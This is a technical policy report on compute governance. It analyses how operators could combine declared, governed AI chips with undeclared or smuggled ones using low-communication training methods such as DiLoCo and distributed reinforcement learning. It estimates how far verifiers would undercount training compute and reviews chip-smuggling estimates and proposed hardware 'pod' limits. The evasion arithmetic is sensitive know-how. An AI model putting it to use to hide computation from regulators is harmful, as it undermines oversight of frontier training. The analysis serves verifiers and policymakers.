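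With such methods, the boundary link is hardly an obstacle to combining governed and ungoverned chips. However, every group must hold the whole model, and the model may learn slightly less from the same data. Reinforcement learning, in which software adjusts a model's weights according to how good its answers are, is even easier to divide. Most of the computing goes into generating the answers, and the chips that do this don't need to exchange data with one another.

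### One round of DiLoCo

As Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) set out in *DiLoCo*, training proceeds in rounds of five steps:

1. All groups start with identical copies of the weights.
2. Each group trains on its own share of the data for H steps with an ordinary optimizer and sends nothing to the others. H is typically several hundred.
3. Each group subtracts its new weights from the old ones. The result is its outer gradient, which records how far the H steps moved each weight.
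4. The groups average their outer gradients, and a second optimizer, the outer optimizer, uses the average to update the old weights.
5. Every group replaces its own weights with the updated ones and begins the next round.

As a formula:

Δ = (1/k) × [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θₖ)]

new θ = OuterOpt(θ, Δ)

Here θ stands for the shared weights at the start of the round, θ₁ to θₖ for the weights of the k groups after their H steps, and OuterOpt for the outer optimizer.

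Suppose two groups start with a weight of 1.00. After 500 steps, group A has lowered it to 0.90 and group B to 0.94. The average of the two changes, 0.10 and 0.06, is 0.08, so plain averaging would set the weight to 0.92. DiLoCo's outer optimizer, Nesterov momentum, also carries forward part of the changes from earlier rounds. Plain averaging performed poorly by comparison in the 2023 tests.

The outer gradient has one number per weight, like an ordinary gradient, so each exchange sends as much data as a data-parallel exchange. But the groups exchange only once every H steps. With H at 500, the groups would exchange the 140 GB of gradients for Llama 2 70B in the HETHUB example every six hours instead of every 43 seconds, which lowers the average rate from 26 Gb/s to 0.05 Gb/s. A 19 Gb/s link would take 59 seconds to carry the data. Even if all the chips stopped during each transfer, they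 would lose only 0.3% of their time.

The 2023 experiments used models with 60 to 400 million weights. In the main experiment, eight groups trained a model with 150 million weights and reached a perplexity of 15.02. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. Ordinary data parallelism with the same amount of data and computing reached 15.30. Running eight times as many steps in sequence reached 14.72 but took eight times as long. Douillard and colleagues note that chips must be alike within a group but can differ between groups.

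### Smaller and less disruptive exchanges

The original method leaves the link idle for most of a round and then sends everything at once. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) divides the weights into fragments and exchanges them at different steps. *Cosine-Gated Adam-Decay* (2026), a paper on a related method, reports that this cuts the required bandwidth by a factor of 2 to 10. The groups also keep training while a fragment is in transit and apply the update a few steps late, which has little effect on quality if the delay is short.

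Longer delays are harder to handle. *LACCO* (2026) describes two ways for groups to avoid waiting at the end of a round. In "delayed" DiLoCo, the groups apply the average from the previous round, which can slow learning because it is out of date. In "eager" DiLoCo, each group replaces its own part of the old average with its latest result. The groups then apply different updates, so their copies of the model can drift apart.

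Compression reduces the traffic further. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo Team (2026) cut each number in the outer gradient from 16 bits to 4. The validation loss, measured on text the model had not trained on, rose by 0.09% with 4 bits and by 32% with 2 bits.

### Chips of different generations in one run

Decoupled DiLoCo also lets the groups, which it calls learners, work at different speeds. Each learner sends fragments of its weights to the syncer, a central program that runs on ordinary processors, and receives updated fragments back. After each step, a learner copies its weights to its hosts' memory, and the syncer collects fragments from there while the accelerators continue training.

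The learners normally don't communicate with each other directly. If one learner consisted of governed chips and another of ungoverned chips, no governed chip would need a direct connection to an ungoverned one. The data would always travel through the hosts, and the extra copying would add almost no overhead at such low data rates.

When a fragment is due, the syncer waits for a minimum number of learners and then, if there is time to spare, a little longer for others. This extra wait is the "grace window". The syncer weights each learner's contribution as follows:

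weight = tokens processed × (tokens processed ÷ steps taken)

Suppose two learners each process a million tokens per step. If one has taken 24 steps since the last exchange and the other 12, the slower learner's contribution counts half as much.

The team tested this with eight learners on two generations of Google's accelerators, called TPUs. The generations were v5e and v5p according to the paper's text, but v6e and v5p according to its results table and Google DeepMind's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026). The team adjusted the number of chips per learner, which left the slowest learner 18% behind the fastest, and then added another 10% of artificial variation. The model had two billion weights and trained on 26 billion tokens.

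| What the syncer waited for | Share of time spent on useful steps | Average text score | Average vision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| One learner | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| One learner, plus the grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Without the grace window, the chips were always busy but the model learned much less. Adding the window raised the model's scores to about the level reached when the syncer waited for every group. If all the chips were busy throughout, mixing efficiency was close to 100%, compared with 80% to 92% in most of the step-by-step tests.

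This is the most direct published evidence that chips of different generations can train together with little loss, but the test was fairly easy because the learners' speeds were fairly similar and the model was small. An operator with much slower ungoverned chips could put more of them in each learner to even out the speeds, as the team did. The team did not train on the newer chips alone, so the results don't directly show how much the older ones added.

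A separate experiment comes closer to that question. The team began with four learners and added others temporarily, so that half of the total computation took place while they were available. With one extra learner, that half should take 1/1.25, or 80%, of its usual time, which shortens the whole run to 90%. The reported times match this ideal almost exactly:

| Extra learners | Training time, Decoupled DiLoCo | Training time, data parallelism |
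|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| 12 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

With data parallelism, a few extra learners made training slower, because the chips had to wait for slow exchanges between sites and for new learners to join. The DiLoCo times match the ideal so closely that they may have been calculated rather than measured. With 12 extra learners, the validation loss was only 0.23% higher for the same total amount of data.

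### Link speed and time spent computing

The team also simulated training a model with five billion weights to estimate the link speed needed for the chips to spend 95% of their time computing. The table gives the results in gigabits per second.

| Sites | Time per step | Data parallelism | Decoupled DiLoCo, 16-bit | Decoupled DiLoCo, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 second | 113 | 1.9 | 0.49 |
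| 2 | 5 seconds | 23 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 1 second | 198 | 3.3 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 5 seconds | 40 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Google DeepMind's announcement compares the 198 Gb/s with the 0.84 Gb/s, a ratio of more than 200. Compression accounts for about a factor of four, and the data-parallel figure doesn't include it. Even the 16-bit figures may be too low. The system divides the model into 24 fragments and exchanges one at every step, so with two sites and one-second steps, it has to send about 3.3 Gb/s rather than 1.9. The simulation probably allows two steps for each transfer without accounting for two fragments then sharing the link.

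The same arithmetic for the Llama 2 70B example gives about 1.1 Gb/s at 16 bits, or 0.3 Gb/s at 4 bits. HETHUB's pipeline needed 12 Gb/s for the same model at the same speed. A traffic limit that stopped training with exchanges at every step could therefore still be well above what training with rare exchanges needs.

In a real test, the team trained a model with 12 billion weights using eight learners in four regions of the United States, connected at 2 to 5 Gb/s. Training ran about as fast as with all the learners in one data centre. Data parallelism over the same connections was more than 10 to 20 times slower, though the team calls this comparison somewhat contrived because nobody planning to use data parallelism would choose such slow links.

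Using separate learners also reduces the training time lost when chips fail. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, eight learners spent 88% of their time on useful steps. With data parallelism, the share was 58% if training could continue without the failed chips and 27% if it could not. The announcement gives only the 27% figure.

### The largest models

*DiLoCoX* (2025) reports training a model with 107 billion weights, the largest in these sources, over a 1 Gb/s network. It describes the model as the largest trained on a decentralised cluster at that time. The model is similar in size to the one Li and colleagues trained with Di-PS.

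*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights that volunteers trained over ordinary internet connections, joining and leaving as they liked. Their chips exchanged heavily compressed outer gradients using SparseLoCo, a variant of DiLoCo. According to *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which introduced SparseLoCo, this was about seven times the scale of the largest earlier decentralised run. The model trained on about a trillion tokens and scored 61% on the MMLU knowledge test.

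The finished model was broadly competitive with centrally trained models of similar size, but other developers had trained those models on different data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of exchanging data rarely. *Covenant-72B* leaves training with a more varied set of participants to future work. It is good evidence that a fairly large model can be trained over slow links, but weaker evidence about mixing different chips.

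### What rare exchange costs in learning

Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo paper provides the best comparison with ordinary training because it compares the same models trained both ways. In each pair of scores, the first is for data parallelism and the second is for Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners.

| Weights | Training tokens | Text scores | Vision scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 26 billion | 55.1 / 54.4 | 38.2 / 37.6 |
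| 2 billion | 1.3 trillion | 64.5 / 64.9 | 50.6 / 52.1 |
| 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5 / 62.8 | 49.3 / 47.2 |
| 5 billion | 1 trillion | 70.1 / 69.8 | 58.7 / 58.8 |
| 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8 / 68.0 | 56.2 / 55.3 |

The text scores are nearly equal. The vision scores are up to two points lower in the shorter runs, but the gap disappears in the longer ones. The gap may also narrow in larger models. The team writes that performance improves predictably with scale, in line with *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025). Still, a model with nine billion weights is small compared with the largest ones.

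*What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025), however, reports that a variant of DiLoCo did worse than data parallelism and that further training did not close the gap. An operator using DiLoCo would need to get many details right.

The penalty depends partly on how often the groups exchange data. In the 2023 tests, exchanging data every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by 2.9% and cut traffic to a twentieth. Exchanging more often than every 500 steps brought diminishing returns.

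The number of groups matters more. Going from eight groups to 64 used eight times as much data and computing but improved perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. Decoupled DiLoCo offers a partial explanation. The outer gradients of different groups point in almost unrelated directions, so they largely cancel when averaged. With four groups, the average is about half as long as each group's outer gradient, and with 16 groups it is about a quarter as long. Decoupled DiLoCo therefore averages lengths and directions separately. With 16 groups, this raised the average vision score from 28.2 to 33.6, still below the 37.6 that eight groups reached.

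Part of the diminishing return comes from using more data per step. When the team added 12 learners to the original four for half of the steps, total computing rose to 2.5 times its original amount, but the validation loss fell by only 1.3%, compared with 1.4% with data parallelism.

An operator who joined one governed group of chips to one ungoverned group would need only two learners, so the penalty should be small. In the team's tests, two and four learners did about as well as eight.

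### Slow groups and full copies

Slow groups also create a problem by basing their updates on weights that the others have already changed. *GeoMesh* (2026) tested an asynchronous form of DiLoCo, in which no group waits for another, on a model with 150 million weights. Training took 7.0 hours, compared with 12.0 for ordinary DiLoCo, but the outdated updates harmed learning so much that the model took longer to reach a given quality. GeoMesh's own method, which balances the groups' workloads and keeps them in step, needed 2.8 hours. In the Decoupled DiLoCo test on mixed TPUs, the grace window prevented most of this harm, but the learners ran at fairly similar speeds.

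Memory is a firmer constraint, because an ungoverned group in DiLoCo must hold the whole model, with its gradients and optimizer state, while in a pipeline it can hold just a few layers. At 16 bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes 1,120 GB, which would fill 14 chips with 80 GB each or 70 older chips with 16 GB each, before counting activations. A model with a trillion weights would need at least 200 of the 80 GB chips. Several thousand ungoverned chips could join such a run as a group of their own, but a few dozen could not unless they kept much of the model in host memory.

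The chips in a group don't have to be in one place, however. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) describes a setup in which a data centre holds one copy of the model while weaker, poorly connected chips split another between them. The weaker chips compress the activations they send each other. This lowers the model's quality somewhat, but the data centre's copy, which is trained without compression, makes up for part of the loss.

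A group that joins late also needs the current weights and optimizer records, which Decoupled DiLoCo copies from another learner. The weights and records together are three times the size of the weights alone. For a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each, that is 420 GB, which takes almost an hour to copy at 1 Gb/s. The other learners keep training during the copy.

### INTELLECT-2: one group answers, another trains

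Reinforcement learning usually follows the main training and teaches a model skills such as mathematics and programming. The company Prime Intellect divided this work between a central cluster and volunteers around the world. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) describe the run in *INTELLECT-2*. They started with QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion weights, and repeated the following steps:

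1. The central cluster sends the latest weights to the volunteers' machines.
2. These machines generate 16 answers to each of 256 mathematics or programming questions.
3. Software gives each answer a score, mainly 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the machines send the answers and scores back.
4. The central cluster compares each score with those of the other answers to the same question. It then adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely.

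Generating the answers took about 4.5 times as much computing as updating the weights, or 82% of the total. Jaghouar and colleagues expect this share to grow because a model must produce more answers to find a correct one as questions get harder. The system also discards questions whose answers all receive the same score, since those answers provide nothing to compare.

The volunteers received far more data than they sent back. The weights took up 62 GB and reached them in 14 minutes on average, at about 590 Mb/s. At roughly four bytes per token, 4,096 answers of 10,000 tokens each come to about 0.16 GB. If the volunteers' chips had all been in one ungoverned cluster, a single copy of the weights per step could have served them all. Sending that copy would take an average of less than 400 Mb/s over the 22 minutes that the central cluster needed for each update.

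Training can be much faster if the governed chips update the weights and the ungoverned chips generate answers. Suppose the ungoverned chips can generate answers half as fast as the governed chips could. Sharing the generation then makes training up to 1.5 times as fast. With enough ungoverned chips to do all the generation, the governed chips could do only updates, and training would be 5.5 times as fast as on the governed chips alone. A verifier who measured computing only on the governed chips would then see less than a fifth of the total.

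INTELLECT-2 had some overhead that such an operator would avoid. Strangers owned the machines, so the system had to check that the machines had used the right model. An operator could skip this check because it would have no reason to distrust its own chips.

### How old the answers can be

By the time answers come back, the central cluster has already updated the model that produced them. In the main run, sending the weights and collecting a full set of checked answers took about 43 minutes, while one update took 21, so INTELLECT-2 trained on answers from a model two updates old.

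Jaghouar and colleagues first tested the effect of such delays on a model with 1.5 billion weights. With delays of up to four updates, its scores rose as fast as with no delay. They suggest that delays of four or five updates could be practical, which would leave time for slower links and chips, but they did not test this at full size. Their larger models also had stability problems, which they attribute mainly to the training formula rather than to delay.

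The full run improved QwQ-32B only slightly. Its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 76.6 to 78.8, and its score on a programming test rose from 66.1 to 67.8, while its ability to follow instructions declined a little. The model had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, which left less room for improvement. The run shows that the division of work is practical, but it is weak evidence that delayed answers work equally well when a model still has much room to improve.

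Other developers use delayed answers inside ordinary data centres. *LlamaRL* (2025) argues mathematically that, with the same chips and memory, separate groups for generating answers and updating the model are faster than one group that alternates between the two. *Part II* (2025), which describes a system called ROLL Flash, points out that a few very long answers hold up each round and that adding chips barely shortens the wait. If the chips can start on new questions in the meantime, extra chips produce more answers, and the paper reports no loss in the model's performance. *History Rhymes* (2025) warns that too many outdated answers teach the model obsolete lessons. Systems also discard answers beyond a set age, so the work of a chip that is too slow may go unused.

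### Why generation suits weaker chips

Generation needs much less memory than training. To generate answers with a model of 32 billion weights, a chip or server must hold about 62 GB of weights, plus working memory for the answers in progress. Training the same model takes about 500 GB before counting activations. Jaghouar and colleagues note that consumer graphics cards can handle generation, and suggest that several machines could share a larger model as a pipeline.

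Each answer is also independent of the others, so the machines that generate answers don't need fast links to one another, and a slow machine just returns fewer answers. In INTELLECT-2, H100 servers finished their batches sooner than weaker machines, and the central cluster used whichever answers arrived first. Rounding differences matter less too, because the central cluster recalculates the probabilities it needs for the update.

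Arithmetic speed is also often less important for generation. A model produces an answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip must read the weights from memory. A chip with fast memory but modest arithmetic can therefore be relatively good at generation. Not every old chip is, however. In the TIDE tests, AMD's MI250 lagged further behind the H100 in generating text than in training a small model.

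Software that divides reinforcement learning among different kinds of GPU already exists, including *AReaL-Hex* (2025) and *HetRL* (2025). AReaL-Hex schedules generation and training across mixed clusters to reduce cost, so an operator could adopt this arrangement for commercial reasons alone.

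## A worked estimate: what ungoverned chips add to a governed cluster

A verifier who knows how fast the declared chips can train needs two more numbers to estimate what undeclared ones would add. The first is r, the ungoverned group's speed as a share of the governed group's when each trains the same model alone. The second is the mixing efficiency, written η here. If the governed group's speed is 1, the two groups reach 1 + r separately, and a joint run that exchanges data at every step reaches:

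speed = η × (1 + r)

Joining the groups speeds up training only if η is greater than 1/(1 + r). The table gives this break-even value and the resulting speed at three efficiencies, close to those measured with HetCCL (80%), HETHUB (92%) and the AMD–NVIDIA pair (98%).

| r | Break-even η | Speed at η = 80% | Speed at η = 92% | Speed at η = 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95.2% | 0.84 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
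| 0.10 | 90.9% | 0.88 | 1.01 | 1.08 |
| 0.25 | 80.0% | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.23 |
| 0.50 | 66.7% | 1.20 | 1.38 | 1.47 |
| 1.00 | 50.0% | 1.60 | 1.84 | 1.96 |
| 2.00 | 33.3% | 2.40 | 2.76 | 2.94 |

### A cluster of 16,384 governed chips

Suppose an operator has declared 16,384 chips that each sustain 400 TFLOP/s, about 40% of an H100's peak. It also has 4,096 undeclared chips of the same model, so r is 0.25. At 92% efficiency, the joint run is 15% faster than a run on the governed chips alone. It would be 25% faster without the loss from mixing, but that loss is 8% of the whole cluster's speed, which equals 10% of the governed chips' speed.

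Suppose the 4,096 undeclared chips are older and sustain only 130 TFLOP/s each, about 42% of an A100's peak. Their r is about 0.08, and the break-even efficiency is 92.5%. At 92% efficiency, the joint run is about 0.5% slower than the governed chips alone.

That small loss comes from applying HETHUB's efficiency to a much smaller addition. HETHUB's AMD chips had 39% of the speed of the larger group they joined. An operator who adds only 8% could keep most of the governed chips in their own pipelines and mix the two kinds in only a few, so an uneven division of layers would slow less of the cluster. The operator can also run a short test and leave the old chips out if they slow training. A verifier should therefore read a speed below 1 in the table as "no gain", and use 1 + r as a cautious upper limit when η is unknown. H2 exceeded that limit in some runs, but only because the groups were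 short of memory when they trained alone.

The value of r also changes over time. If the operator replaced the governed chips with ones 2.5 times as fast and kept the same ungoverned chips, r would fall from 0.25 to 0.10.

### Groups that exchange data rarely

With DiLoCo and similar methods, a slow addition doesn't hold the governed chips back, and the speed is:

speed = 1 + ε × r

Here ε is the fraction of the added work that brings the model closer to the quality the operator wants. Any positive ε gives some gain, so there is no break-even size. But ε can fall to zero or below if a slow group's outdated updates interfere with learning.

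To measure ε, someone has to compare how long the governed chips need to reach a given loss alone and how long the two groups need together:

ε = (time alone ÷ time together − 1) ÷ r

If the governed chips alone need 90 days and both groups together need 75, with r at 0.25, then ε is (90 ÷ 75 − 1) ÷ 0.25, or 0.8. This value is only illustrative. Tests of Decoupled DiLoCo suggest that the learning penalty with two groups is small, but they used much smaller models.

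The faster method depends on the size of the addition. At an efficiency of 92% and r = 0.25, training in step gives a 15% gain, so rare exchange is better if ε is above 0.6. If the ungoverned group is as fast as the governed one, that threshold rises to 0.84. For the 4,096 older chips, rare exchange is better at any positive ε.

### Leaving the ungoverned chips on other work

The operator could also keep the two groups apart and use the ungoverned chips for experiments, smaller models or serving users. The table compares the three choices, with η at 92% and ε at 0.8. It gives the main run's speed and the capacity left for other jobs as shares of the governed cluster's speed.

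| Use of the ungoverned chips | 4,096 equal chips: main run | 4,096 equal chips: other jobs | 4,096 older chips: main run | 4,096 older chips: other jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined in step | 1.15 | 0 | 0.995 | 0 |
| Joined with rare exchange | 1.20 | 0 | 1.07 | 0 |
| Kept separate | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

As long as η is below 100%, joining the groups in step reduces the total work the operator gets done but puts more of it into one model. With the equal chips, the operator gives up other work equal to 25% of the governed cluster's speed to make the main run 15% faster, which shortens it from 90 days to 78. This might be worthwhile for a developer racing to release a model. With the older chips, joining the groups would be hard to justify unless they exchanged data rarely.

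Ungoverned chips can still help the main model by running separate jobs. They could generate the answers for reinforcement learning, as in INTELLECT-2, or try out settings before the governed chips begin an expensive run.

### Ninety days of training

Laws and agreements usually set limits on the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, not on speed. For the governed chips alone, 90 days of training comes to:

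16,384 × 400 trillion × 7.776 million seconds ≈ 5.1 × 10²⁵ operations

The next table shows the total with ungoverned chips added. When exchange is rare, the total includes every operation, even those that improve the model little, because a limit on operations would apply to them too.

| Ungoverned chips added | Total when joined in step (η = 92%) | Total with rare exchange | Share of operations on ungoverned chips |
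|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 × 10²⁵ | 5.1 × 10²⁵ | 0% |
| 4,096 older | 5.1 × 10²⁵ | 5.5 × 10²⁵ | 7.5% |
| 4,096 equal | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 20% |
| 16,384 equal | 9.4 × 10²⁵ | 10.2 × 10²⁵ | 50% |

How much the declared total understates the real one depends on how the verifier calculates it. For the 4,096 equal chips joined in step, a verifier who multiplies the number of declared chips by their usual speed gets 5.1 × 10²⁵ operations, 13% below the real total. A verifier who measures the operations that the governed chips actually perform gets 4.7 × 10²⁵, 20% too low, because those chips now lose some of their time to mixing. In general, the second method misses r/(1 + r) of the total. Hardware failures or a change of software could also cause the governed chips' 8% drop in activity, so the drop is not a reliable warning sign.

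The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, a law on frontier models, applies above 10²⁶. The governed chips alone pass the EU threshold in 18 days, so adding ungoverned chips doesn't change whether this run is covered. The ungoverned chips matter more if the operator keeps them separate, because over 90 days the 4,096 equal chips could train their own model with 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to pass the EU threshold without the verifier seeing any of it.

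To reach 10²⁶ operations in 90 days by training in step, the operator would need about 18,600 ungoverned chips of the same model, more chips than it has declared. But these thresholds count operations over the whole run, however long it lasts. The governed chips alone would reach 10²⁶ after 177 days. Adding 4,096 ungoverned chips of the same model would shorten that to 154 days, so a modest undeclared group mainly brings the date forward.

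As of mid-2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing used in AI, estimated that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is almost ten times what the governed cluster performs in 90 days. Larger runs may have followed, since Epoch AI finds that the computing used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a 15% gain equals about one month of growth, and the 84% gain from doubling the cluster equals about four and a half months. The first model in Epoch AI's data to exceed 10²⁶ operations was Grok-3, in February 2025, and the institute projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

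### How many ungoverned chips are there?

The most closely studied ungoverned chips are those smuggled into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity, but a third of China's. If all the chips that China imported legally or made itself were governed, r for the whole country would be about 0.55, with a range of about 0.25 to 1.3.

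Epoch AI estimates the figure in two ways. The first starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say left lawful supply chains, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch lowers that number to account for false or exaggerated claims, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling, which gives a median of 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells, which gives 700,000. The final estimate combines the two.

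The main uncertainty is the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch AI's median is 25%, with a 90% interval of 10% to 80%. It bases this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be quite different from the rate for smuggling. Epoch AI also averages the simulated results from its two methods, which makes the final interval narrower than either method's. If both methods share an error, such as relying on press reports that exaggerate the trade, averaging would hide it.

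Two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged total. The Super Micro prosecution accounts for 141,000 H100-equivalents. Chips that could not be located at Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out computing, account for another 111,000. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's audit found about 86,000 of the company's 136,000 chips. NVIDIA later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies any smuggling. If NVIDIA is right, the alleged total falls by more than a third.

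Other estimates disagree by a wide margin:

- CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, puts the number smuggled in 2024 at around 140,000 chips, or between 1% and 40% of the training capacity China acquired that year. This gives only limited support to Epoch AI's figure, because Epoch AI based its market method on the CNAS model.
- Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, report that restricted NVIDIA chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. They work at SemiAnalysis, which sells the underlying data. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this to between 1.5 and 2.1 million chips by dividing by the rated power of a single chip. If the 1.5 gigawatts includes cooling and the rest of the server, the number is lower.
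- C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, documented 50 diverted shipments worth only $13.4 million. It searched six months of government records and writes that its findings almost certainly understate the real volume.
- NVIDIA calls smuggling insignificant. In Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, a spokesperson puts diversion at under half a per cent, citing recent court cases. Court cases reveal only the smuggling that investigators have caught.

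Trade statistics offer a partial check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices and mix of chips in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. But mismatches in trade data are common, and Nanos and colleagues note that the customs category for servers also includes those without AI chips. The data support the view that smuggling is substantial but don't establish how large it is.

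Converting any of these stocks into r introduces another error. An H100-equivalent measures peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* warns that this leaves out memory and software. The measure is especially misleading for A100s, which can't double their training speed by using 8-bit arithmetic. If the governed chips did so, the older chips in the example would have an r of 0.04 instead of 0.08.

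Smuggling is only one source of ungoverned chips. Chinese companies also rent many chips abroad, which is generally legal. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips made up a fifth of China's computing capacity in November 2026, and a third of capacity in clusters large enough for frontier training, though it describes these numbers as illustrative. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together are almost half of China's total, which would make r nearly 1 if a verifier could see only the rest. None of these figures covers old chips that operators own lawfully.

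### What one operator might hold

A national stock does not belong to one operator, and assembling it for one run would be difficult, so the reported cases better indicate what a single cluster might gain. The table compares them with the 16,384 governed chips, assuming those are H100s. The Super Micro entry applies Epoch AI's conversion for the whole case to the $510 million of servers that prosecutors say reached China.

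| Stock | H100-equivalents | r | Break-even η |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical large order from one grey-market vendor | 300 | 0.02 | 98% |
| An order for a Chinese appliance company | 2,400 | 0.15 | 87% |
| Super Micro servers allegedly sent to China in April and May 2025 | about 29,000 | 1.8 | 36% |
| Chips NVIDIA did not find in its first Megaspeed audit | 111,000 | 6.8 | 13% |

An operator would gain little by adding a few hundred smuggled chips to a cluster this large, but the bigger shipments could more than double its speed even at poor mixing efficiency. A verifier concerned with pooling would therefore learn more from investigating a few large diversions than from counting every small seller.

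A verifier can also allow for undeclared chips when applying a threshold. If it measures D operations on the governed chips, the real total may be as high as D × (1 + r). For the verifier to be confident that a run stayed below 10²⁶ operations, the measured total would have to be under 8 × 10²⁵ if r could be 0.25, 5 × 10²⁵ if it could be 1, and 1.3 × 10²⁵ if it could be 6.8.

Tang and Tran (2026) describe the same problem with rented computing in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*. Members of their working group at the Institute for Security and Technology warned that if a developer could split a job among about ten clusters, monitoring thresholds might have to be ten times lower. The formula gives the same factor of ten, because nine unseen clusters as fast as the declared one make r equal to 9. The US export rule of November 2026 already sets a low limit. ChinaTalk reports that suppliers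 need a licence to provide chips to an overseas data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Tang and Tran point out a drawback of lower thresholds, which is that cloud companies would have to collect more information about researchers, start-ups and other lawful customers.

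## Fixed sets and pods: chips that connect only to authorised peers

The estimates in the previous section assume that a governed chip will exchange data with any chip its owner connects to it. Under several proposals made since 2023, a governed chip would instead communicate at high speed only with an authorised group of other chips, called a pod, and would refuse all other connections. No chip on the market enforces such a rule. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 governance mechanisms for feasibility and gives this one the lowest of four grades, "speculative".

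A pod would block direct, fast links between governed and ungoverned chips. The slower route through the host needs its own controls. Even then, a limit loose enough for ordinary work may let separate groups of chips train together if they exchange data only rarely.

### From an export rule to the pod

The idea grew out of US export policy. In October 2023 the Commerce Department tightened its limits on AI chip exports and asked for comments on technical safeguards in the chips. Ansari traces one proposal to that request. The proposal would limit communication between a chip and anything outside its pod to less than 1 GB/s.

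In January 2024 Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, published a design they called the "fixed set". The manufacturer would assemble a group of chips that communicate with each other at full speed but have only slow connections to everything else. A customer could run finished models or train small ones on a set, but could not easily combine many sets into a supercomputer. Kulp and colleagues were looking for features that would justify exempting a chip from export controls.

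In 2025, O'Gara and colleagues, including Kulp, proposed a more flexible design. Each chip checks the identity of other chips before exchanging data and accepts only a limited number of peers. A regulator can change this limit after the sale. Chips check the limit periodically and restrict or close some connections if the regulator has lowered it. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest that chips encrypt everything they send to other chips. Only authorised devices would receive the keys needed to connect.

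### How slow the outside connection must be

Ansari notes that nobody has published a quantitative analysis of which bandwidth limit would prevent frontier training without blocking legitimate work. The Llama 2 70B example from the earlier sections gives a rough idea of how a limit would affect training. On HETHUB's cluster, pipeline traffic between the two groups came to about 12 Gb/s, or 1.5 GB/s. A limit of 1 GB/s for a whole pod would slow the pipeline to two thirds of its speed. Decoupled DiLoCo would need only 0.14 GB/s, so the limit would not slow it down.

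A rule on outside bandwidth has to specify a total for the pod, because the same limit applied to each chip separately would achieve much less. HETHUB's 128 AMD chips could then together send 128 GB/s, about 85 times what the pipeline needed. Only tensor parallelism would still need more bandwidth than the limit allowed.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a much lower limit. Special network equipment would have a physical switch with two settings, such as 1 Mb/s and 400 Gb/s, and inspectors could see which one was in use. At 1 Mb/s, a pod could send out about 31,000 tokens per second, enough for many users of a finished model. But a single exchange of DiLoCo's updates for a 70-billion-weight model would take more than three days, even with the updates compressed to four bits per number.

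Loading that model into the pod at the low speed would take 13 days, so the proposal allows occasional periods at high speed, for instance once every 48 hours. At 400 Gb/s the model loads in three seconds. A full set of DiLoCo updates could leave just as quickly, so the equipment would have to let data in during these periods without letting a similar amount out. Answers for reinforcement learning could still leave at the low speed, as ordinary text does, but the chips generating them would receive new weights only every two days.

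Small pods can also limit lawful uses. A pod of eight chips with 80 GB of memory each holds 640 GB, too little for a model with a trillion weights stored at two bytes each. Spreading the model over several pods would make it very slow to run.

### How a governed chip refuses

O'Gara and colleagues regard combining the identity checks of different devices into one architecture as an open question. The steps below combine the parts they describe, using ordinary cryptographic practice. Suppose chip X tries to connect to chip A, which is governed.

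1. X sends a certificate, which links its public key to its identity. The maker signed the certificate when it gave the chip its private key. A checks the maker's signature.
2. A sends X a nonce, the fresh random number used in attestation.
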